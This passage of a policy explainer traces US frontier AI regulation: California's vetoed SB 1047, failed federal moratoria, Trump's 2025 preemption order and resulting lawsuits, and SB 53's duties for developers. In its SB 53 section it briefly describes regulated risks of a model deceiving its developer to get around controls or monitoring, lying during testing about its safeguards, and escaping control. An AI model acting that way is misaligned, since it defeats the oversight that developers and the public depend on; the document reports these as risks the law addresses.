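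| Fines possible before any harm | Fines only after harm or for an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| Developers must give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Developers must take "reasonable care" | Anthropic had criticised the old standard |
| Developers and cloud providers must publish uniform prices | No pricing rule | Anthropic, startups and larger companies |
| No permanent cost threshold for fine-tuning | Fine-tuning below $10 million creates no duties | Anthropic and open-source developers |

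Wiener gave a more practical motive in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*. He said he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom, at a time when California had a huge budget deficit and a new state agency would have been an easy target.

Under the final text, a court could still issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, before anyone was hurt. The bill was therefore stricter than KQED suggested when it also reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Anthropic had wanted tighter limits on these injunctions, 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, narrower whistleblower rules, and an end to the requirement that cloud companies identify customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model. It got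 none of these. The amended bill also kept the audits and the release ban, so it still had substantive requirements.

### Support and opposition

In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The company thought the compliance burden was manageable. It also valued a legal duty to be honest about safety practices, since nothing then stopped a developer from misleading the public about them. It blamed much of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it said had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

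On the same day, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that weapons risks were a national security matter for federal agencies, which had the expertise. He also warned of a patchwork of state laws and said engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (Silicon Republic, 2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. That is largely fair, since Kwon's complaint was about which government should act. Leaving California would not have exempted a firm that still did business there. Wiener recalled similar warnings about the state's 2018 privacy law and said companies had not left.

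Kwon cited Biden's executive order and bills in Congress as evidence that federal policy was coming. Five months later Trump revoked the order, and Congress still has not passed a frontier AI law.

Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta was mainly concerned about open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. It argued that developers would stop releasing them if they could be held responsible for whatever others did with their code. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, said legislators should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the technology. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American models within a year. The best open models now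 come from China, although the bill did not become law.

The concern about open models was reasonable, because a company cannot recall weights that others have copied. The August amendments reduced the risk to developers but did not remove it. A developer could still have been liable if its model had materially helped a criminal build a dangerous one, but not if the criminal could have built an equally dangerous model without it.

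Other objections fitted earlier versions of the bill better. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom to veto it, objecting to "unrealistic guarantees" and liability "regardless of culpability". By then the bill required reasonable care, a standard under which liability depends mainly on culpability.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have been covered by the bill, said the decision was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass it. Researchers were also divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it.

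The most unusual opposition came from Democrats in Congress. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren told Wiener that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the standardised tests developers would need did not exist. She thought the bill neglected proven harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and warned that no entrepreneur would build on a model its developer could switch off. Under the final text, that risk applied only to startups renting access to a developer's model, not to those running their own copy, and developers can already withdraw rented access.

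Eight House members from California urged Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged "great improvements" in the amended version but still opposed it. They argued that a developer in another state could release an open model that Californians would download. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener, also objected.

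Wiener's office claimed that polls had repeatedly shown overwhelming support for SB 1047 among voters of both parties, and even stronger support among tech workers. The statement included neither the percentages nor the questions, and the claim is weak evidence without the questions' wording. Few voters knew the bill's details, so their answers would have depended heavily on whether a pollster described safety tests for the largest companies or penalties for startups.

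The votes are better documented. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records three:

| Date | Chamber | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 28 August 2024 | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August 2024 | Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine over the summer, even though the August amendments had made the bill milder.

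### Newsom's reasons and the replies

Newsom had shown doubts as early as May, when he told an AI symposium that California could put itself in a "perilous position" if it regulated too much or chased "a shiny object". TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill* reported that he hinted at a veto again in September, at a Salesforce conference.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued above all that a model's size and cost are poor measures of its danger. He said that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".

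Newsom had a point, because Biden's order had set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data, and SB 1047 had no equivalent. A biological model that cost $5 million to train would have been exempt however dangerous it was, and the Government Operations Agency could not have changed that, because the $100 million minimum was fixed. But that gap was a reason to add smaller models to the bill, and hardly a reason to leave the largest ones without any rules. Adding smaller models would also have brought in startups, which many opponents feared. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

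Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Wiener's statement did not answer this directly, but the bill's design suggests a reply. A chatbot that drafts emails might also explain how to make a pathogen, and its developer cannot know in advance what each user will ask. Newsom's use-based approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software better than a general-purpose model that anyone can misuse.

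Newsom also complained that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI capabilities were developing. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill had no basis in evidence "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement does not settle the matter, because other experts opposed the bill and Lofgren was right that reliable tests were scarce. But SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models and record the results, which would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted.

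The governor also wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. The amended bill was fairly flexible. Companies would have written their own protocols and reviewed them every year, and the state could have updated the compute threshold annually. Anthropic had told Newsom that the best regulation would be "very adaptable" and had given outside audits and open-ended procedural requirements as examples. SB 1047 had both, though Anthropic worried that the state might apply the audit rules too rigidly.

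Finally, Newsom pointed out that the US AI Safety Institute was already writing guidance, state agencies were studying threats to infrastructure, and he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days. Wiener replied that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and that the veto left developers facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Biden's reporting requirement was still in force, but neither it nor the institute could stop a developer from releasing a model.

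Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress failed to act. Wiener said Newsom's office had not offered the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill, and that he would have welcomed them then.

### Why the legislature did not override

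An override needed two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. The Senate's final vote of 30 met that threshold. The Assembly's 48 was six short, but 15 members had not voted, so an override was within reach if every supporter voted the same way again.

But it is easier to vote for a bill than to override a governor's veto. Democrats controlled both chambers, and the first override in more than forty years would have publicly defeated a governor of their own party whose signature they needed on other bills. Vetoes were also not unusual: KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills* reported that Newsom had rejected 183 bills that season, or 18 per cent of those he received.

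The timing did not favor an override. The deadline for passing bills had been 31 August, a month before the veto. The California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024) of 8 October lists other vetoed bills awaiting a vote, including one listed since June. The two-year session ended on 30 November without an override of SB 1047. Wiener did not call for one in his statement on the veto, and said he would instead work with Newsom's new group of AI experts the following year.

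### Did the companies defeat the bill?

Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said the veto demonstrated "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) also noted that the veto followed fierce opposition from technology companies. Newsom began his case by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the industry's importance to the state was evidently on his mind. His main argument, that the bill left out small models, also suggests industry influence, because he could have asked for a law that covered them during the seven months the bill was before the legislature.

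The AI companies opposing SB 1047 lost by wide margins in both chambers, despite months of lobbying. The industry was also divided. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents and Anthropic and Musk as cautious supporters. Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he rejected OpenAI's central argument that only the federal government should regulate frontier models.

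Alternatively, the decision may have depended on one official's view of an imperfect bill. SB 1047 had weaknesses, including the fixed cost minimum, the gap for fine-tuning and a release ban that depended on the undefined word "unreasonable". Some of Newsom's reasoning also seems to have come from politicians and academics. Lofgren had told Wiener that she supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the same phrase appears in the veto message. After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li and other experts for advice on new rules. Lofgren represented part of Silicon Valley and Li had worked for Google, so neither was wholly separate from the industry, but their arguments about evidence were not simply the companies' arguments.

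The two explanations are hard to separate because both predict a veto. Both also fit Newsom's decision a year later to sign SB 53, a lighter bill informed by his experts' report. No public document shows that lobbying changed his mind, but his written reasons do not rule it out.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, with its release ban, audits and injunctions, and only the governor's veto kept it from becoming law. The claim that companies can block any strong law is therefore too broad for this case. Opponents could stop the bill without winning over the legislature because they needed only the governor to have doubts, and critics outside the industry gave him respectable reasons for them.

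## Federal attempts to cancel state AI laws, from May 2025

In 2025, the year after Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, Republicans in Washington tried to stop every state from regulating AI. They failed twice in Congress, and President Trump then signed an executive order directing federal agencies to act against state AI laws.

### The moratorium in the House

The first attempt was a clause in H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill of more than 1,000 pages mostly about taxes, spending and immigration. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the text. The clause would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems included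 any statistical process that produced a score or recommendation to influence a human decision, so an ordinary credit score would probably have qualified.

The ban had two exceptions. States could still enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. They could also enforce a law if its main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy, it put no special requirements on AI beyond those in federal law, and any fee was reasonable. A law had to meet all three conditions, so a general consumer-protection law would have failed the first even if it treated AI like any other technology. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggested that courts might still read the ban narrowly, as covering only laws directly about AI, because they presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law.

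A state law on frontier developers would have had no such exception, so the state could not have enforced it until 2035 unless it carried criminal penalties. California legislators had removed the new criminal liability from SB 1047 to make the bill milder, but under the moratorium that kind of concession would have made a law easier to cancel.

The House passed the budget bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, largely along party lines. Members voted once on the whole package, so the close result is poor evidence of what they thought about AI. Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) reported that supporters of the moratorium wanted to end a confusing patchwork of state laws and give Congress room to write its own. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the exception for criminal penalties was a late addition.

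### Broadband money in the Senate

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd rule restricts what such a bill may contain. Any senator can object to a clause that is not mainly about the budget, and if the objection is valid, keeping the clause takes 60 votes. Republicans had 53 seats, and a plain ban on state laws was clearly open to this objection.

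Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on spending. His version of 5 June added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet access. Roll Call (2025) reported that a state could receive this money only if it paused its AI regulations. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the new version.

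Senators then disagreed about how much money a state would lose by refusing. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee argued that the text let federal officials take back all $42.45 billion in BEAD money already promised to the states and attach the condition when they paid it out again. Split equally among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, which California could easily have turned down. The $42.45 billion averages about $850 million per state, and few governors would have given that up to keep an AI law.

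The Texas Tribune (2025) listed four of Cruz's fellow Republicans among the leading opponents: Rand Paul of Kentucky, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It also noted that Texas could lose the money because it had just enacted a broad AI law.

### The five-year compromise and the vote

Blackburn's main concerns were children's online safety and the rights of performers, which are important to the music industry in her state. On the weekend before the final vote, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause from ten years to five and to let states keep laws on those subjects. But Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* reported that even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

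Critics thought this limit cancelled the exemptions. The Institute for Law & AI judged that the text probably failed to protect the laws it was meant to save, and expected much litigation over the new test. A coalition of more than 130 organisations similarly argued that many of these laws burdened AI systems on purpose, because states had passed them specifically to deal with algorithms. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes the coalition's statement. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, called the compromise worse than the original in one respect, because it could block even long-standing common law, the rules judges have developed on matters such as negligence.

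Blackburn abandoned the deal less than a day after making it. On the night of 30 June, she joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether. She said on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes, according to the AP report *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, carried by WCCB Charlotte. "But you know who has passed it? It is our states," she said. After 4 a.m. on 1 July, during a session of about 27 hours, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

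### What 99 senators were voting for

The moratorium drew unusually broad opposition. State legislators signed a letter against it, 260 of them Republicans, 259 Democrats and one independent. Forty state attorneys general objected, as did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. Parents of children who had died as a result of online harms also urged senators to reject it. Trump's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported the moratorium. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), it was also the top priority for large companies including Microsoft and Meta.

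The vote was not evidence of near-unanimous support for regulating frontier AI, because senators who still wanted a moratorium gained nothing by voting to keep one that was about to lose. Cruz had obviously not changed his mind about state regulation, but he withdrew the compromise after Blackburn abandoned it, and the IAPP reported that he voted to strike the provision he had proposed.

The opponents' reasons also had little to do with catastrophic risk. Axios (2025) described Republicans who valued their own states' AI laws and did not want to endanger popular internet grants. Blackburn spoke of children, broadcasters and musicians, and none of the exemptions she got from Cruz would have covered a law on frontier developers. No state had such a law in force on 1 July 2025, so no senator was voting to protect an existing one. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank opposed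 to preemption, attributed the defeat to serious drafting flaws and procedural problems, which a better draft could avoid.

The real margin was probably small. Cruz claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. Without her, the 47 Democrats and independents would have needed four Republican votes to strike the moratorium. Hawley, Paul and Johnson had opposed it, and Susan Collins of Maine helped to propose its removal. If all four had voted to remove it, the result would have been 51 to 49. So Cruz was too confident, but if one of the four had accepted the compromise, Congress might have blocked state frontier AI laws until 2030.

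### The defence bill

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025 with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as one it has to pass. That status attracts proposals that might fail alone. The law firm Fisher Phillips reported that Sacks led a last-minute push to add preemption and that major AI developers supported a federal standard.

On 2 December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for a ban on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported fierce opposition from Democrats and from several Republican legislators and governors, and said it was never clear what the ban's text would have been. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* also credited a campaign by parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers with getting the ban dropped. The defence bill was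 harder to use than the budget bill in one respect, because it does not go through reconciliation. Republicans would therefore have needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and an undefined ban gave Democrats no reason to help.

These two defeats count against the idea that the largest technology companies get whatever they want from Congress. In 2025 they had the president on their side, and his party controlled both chambers. But they were trying to pass a measure, which is much harder in Congress than blocking one. The same difficulty had protected frontier developers from federal legislation under Biden.

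### The order of 11 December 2025

Nine days after Scalise's announcement, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He complained that 50 sets of state rules were hard to comply with, particularly for startups; that some state laws forced companies to build ideological bias into their models; and that some states were regulating beyond their borders. He wanted Congress to set a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until it did, he wanted action against the most onerous state laws.

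| Section | Who must act | Instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state laws and refer some to the task force | 11 March 2026 |
| 5 | Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March 2026 |
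| 5 | All agencies | Consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones | 90 days after the list |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| 8 | White House advisers | Draft a federal law that preempts conflicting state laws | None |

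Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination was the only state law Trump named, but parts of the order could also affect frontier legislation. The list had to include any law that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Frontier AI laws such as SB 53 consist mostly of disclosure duties, so a hostile official could try to put them on the list. A federal disclosure standard under section 6 would overlap with these laws even more directly.

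Section 5 concerned BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its networks. For other grants, an agency could ask a state that already had an offending law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. Such agreements, made grant by grant, would come close to the moratorium Congress had rejected.

Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The exceptions did not include laws on catastrophic risk, though the advisers could add "other topics". The exceptions applied only to the draft federal law, so the order did not prevent the task force from challenging a state law on child safety.

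### What an order can do to a state statute

Trump's order could not itself cancel a state law or excuse a company from obeying it. A policy declared in an order is not law, so a judge could not strike down a state statute merely because it was more than minimally burdensome. Federal officials have to use the powers they already have to act against state laws.

The first of these is to sue. The Justice Department must then show that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The first ground mentioned in Trump's order is interstate commerce. The Constitution stops states from discriminating against trade with other states or burdening it excessively, but this argument is hard to win against a law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling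 pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Safety duties for AI developers would also apply to both Californian and out-of-state companies. The First Amendment argument against compelled disclosure looks more promising, but the department would have to make it separately against each law.

The federal government can also use grants to put pressure on states, but Congress decides what conditions come with them, and an agency can add only those that Congress has allowed. The order therefore restricts BEAD money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Agencies can also override state law through regulations, but only where Congress has authorized them to. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, denies that the Federal Trade Commission has any such power. No statute expressly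 gives the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, authority over AI models.

### The lawsuits

The Attorney General set up the task force in a January 2026 memo. The federal government first acted against a state AI law on 24 April, when the Justice Department (2026) asked to join a lawsuit over the Colorado law that Trump had named. Elon Musk's company xAI had filed the suit on 9 April. Colorado enacted the law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring, lending and student admissions, and it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

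The department challenged the Colorado law on equality grounds. The law required companies to guard against disparate impact, which occurs when a system applies the same criteria to everyone but produces worse results for one group. The department argued that this forced companies to discriminate by race and sex to even out the results. It also objected to the law's exemption for algorithms designed to increase diversity. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the department did not use the interstate commerce argument in its complaint or mention the new task force in its public statement. The equality argument would be little use against a frontier law, which concerns weapons and cyberattacks rather than how developers treat different groups.

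Colorado changed the law before any judge had ruled on the case. The state first agreed temporarily not to enforce it against xAI. Then on 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them, explain unfavourable decisions, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. EPIC complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI*, an unsigned explainer from October, says litigation over the remaining provisions is continuing.

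It is uncertain how much the federal government contributed to this retreat. Businesses had criticised the law since 2024, the state had already delayed it, and Polis, a Democrat, had supported the moratorium in Congress, as the IAPP reported in 2025, so Colorado might well have weakened the law anyway. Still, a state facing both a rich company and the Justice Department has a reason to settle early, so a federal lawsuit can succeed without a ruling.

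Minnesota did not back down from its ban on AI tools that "nudify" people by generating realistic sexual images of them. The legislature had passed the ban with only one vote against, setting penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated freedom of speech. *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supported the company. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms strongly favoured the state. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* adds that he also faulted the company for waiting nearly three months to sue, and that xAI appealed the same day. The ban remains in force, but Frank has yet to decide whether it is constitutional.

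Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act appears to have faced a lawsuit by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a 29 November review of the year's preemption disputes, mentions court action only over Colorado's law. This could change quickly, since xAI challenged both the Colorado and Minnesota laws only in the last months before they took effect. The absence of a challenge may also reflect how little SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, since a company that already publishes a safety framework has less reason to pay for a constitutional case.

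### Money, agencies and the draft law

The rest of the order has moved slowly. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted in April that the Commerce Department's list had been due on 11 March. Broadband Breakfast's November review mentions neither a published list nor any funds withheld from states. If the department never published the list, most of the other measures could not start, because the broadband conditions apply to states with listed laws and the communications commission's deadline runs from the list's publication.

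The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendation on 20 March, asking for a minimally burdensome national standard. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Congress has not enacted it.

The Federal Trade Commission missed its March deadline, and on 1 July voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a draft statement. In the draft, the commission took the view that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed that law by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Even a final statement would only give the commission's opinion, which a court could reject.

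By June, states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in all of 2025, according to a count by the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, cited in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). The threat of losing money or being sued evidently did not stop legislators from proposing laws, but it may have persuaded some to propose weaker ones. A count of bills would not show this.

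### The case for one national rule

The argument for a single national rule is stronger for frontier models than for most other uses of AI. A hospital in Colorado can configure its diagnostic software to follow Colorado law, but a developer trains one model, sells it everywhere, and cannot reasonably train a different one for each state. If California requires a precaution during training, people in Ohio get a model built under California's rule, though they had no vote on it. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio made a similar argument about AI in general, telling Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives interstate commerce to Congress.

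State rules may also conflict. One state might require a developer to publish a test result that another state considers too dangerous to reveal. Even laws that don't conflict have their own definitions, deadlines and reports. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force in July 2025 and nearly 1,000 pending proposals. A large company can pay lawyers to help it comply with every state's law, but a startup may not be able to, so the patchwork could protect from competition the companies that regulation is supposed to restrain. In an article for Lawfare, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argued that the cost would also weaken the United States in its competition with China.

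Supporters of strict regulation also have reasons to prefer a federal law. Federal agencies have the access to intelligence and the weapons expertise needed to judge whether a model could help build a pathogen, and few state offices do. A federal law would also protect people in states that never pass their own, and developers could not escape it by avoiding business in California or New York. If competition between companies is the problem, the law should cover as many of them as possible.

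### The states' reply

State officials answer that nobody has offered them a national standard. The moratorium would have replaced state laws with nothing, and the 2025 order also imposed no safety duties on developers. Most of the arguments for a national standard are reasons for Congress to enact one, but they do not explain why states should stop regulating before it does. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress on 24 September 2026 to establish a comprehensive framework immediately, so at least these states do not oppose federal regulation as such.

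The cost argument is also weaker for frontier developers than the figure of 1,000 bills suggests. Most proposals never become law, and many concern deepfakes, hiring or chatbots for children. The state frontier laws apply to a small number of companies that spend billions of dollars on computing, and a startup that uses their models does not have to write a safety framework. If several states ask for similar documents, a company can reuse most of its work.

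States can also act sooner and learn from one another's mistakes. Congress could then copy whatever worked into a federal floor. A floor would not satisfy companies that want a single set of rules, because California could still add requirements, and these would affect everyone when a model is sold nationwide. The choice is therefore partly between uniformity and protection against a weak federal law. Because the administration describes safety reporting as a burden, supporters of regulation have good reason to want that protection.

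The history of privacy law gives both sides a reason to compromise. States began passing their own privacy laws when Congress did not act, and Republicans in Congress wanted a federal law that would override them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that disagreement over preemption had caused the recent federal privacy bills to fail. Companies still face the patchwork of state laws they complained about, and people in states without a privacy law still lack comprehensive protection.

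## California's SB 53 of September 2025

While Republicans in Congress were trying to cancel state AI laws, California was preparing a new one. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. He then asked three experts to provide one: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Their group released a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and published its final report on 17 June. Senator Wiener drew on it for a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September.

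### What the experts recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach without taking a position on any bill. It argued that because developers know more about their models than anyone else, the state should make them publish what they know and help outsiders check it.

The group was more willing to act on incomplete evidence than Newsom had been in his veto message. It argued that evidence includes forecasts, simulations and the history of other industries as well as harm that has already happened, just as people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. The group also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all warned that their upcoming models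 might cross the companies' own danger thresholds.

The main recommendations were:

- **Publication:** Developers should disclose more about their safety practices, security and testing before release. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score for openness about safeguards was 31 per cent.
- **Outside assessment:** Independent researchers should be able to test models without the developer banning or suing them.
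- **Whistleblowers:** The law should consider protecting employees who report serious risks even when the company has broken no law, for instance by ignoring its own safety policy.
- **Incident reports:** Developers should have to report a narrow list of events at first, and users should be able to report voluntarily.
- **Thresholds:** Lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone, though it can serve as a cheap first filter.

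Bommasani and colleagues warned that transparency is "often insufficient" without a way to verify what companies publish. SB 53 followed most of their advice on publication, whistleblowers and incidents, but left out compulsory outside assessment.

### Which developers the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It omits SB 1047's $100 million cost test, so a model stays covered even if cheaper chips bring its training cost below that amount. The count also includes fine-tuning and other later training, so the law covers models that pass the threshold only through fine-tuning, which SB 1047 appears to have missed.

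Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It becomes a "large frontier developer", and takes on most of the law's duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold little would have only the lighter duties.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

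### What developers must do

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The law does not dictate what the developer decides on any of these subjects. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" developers manage these risks. On that reading, a developer could cover the subject of outside assessors by saying it uses none.

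A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to provide only basic product information: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all this in the system cards that many already publish with new models.

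A developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before customers can, so SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

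- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

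A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Only the deception category covers events that have not yet hurt anyone. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was injured or killed. Senator Scott Wiener's press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* calls the deception rule the first of its kind in the world and gives the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its safeguards against bioweapons work.

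Frontier developers may not retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection covers only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report legal violations. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done about the complaint.

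The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what it must, makes a materially false statement about its risks or safety practices, or breaks its own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored its duty to report incidents would apparently face no fine under the law.

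SB 53 also bars cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Congress had just declined to place a similar restriction on the states.

### How SB 53 differs from SB 1047

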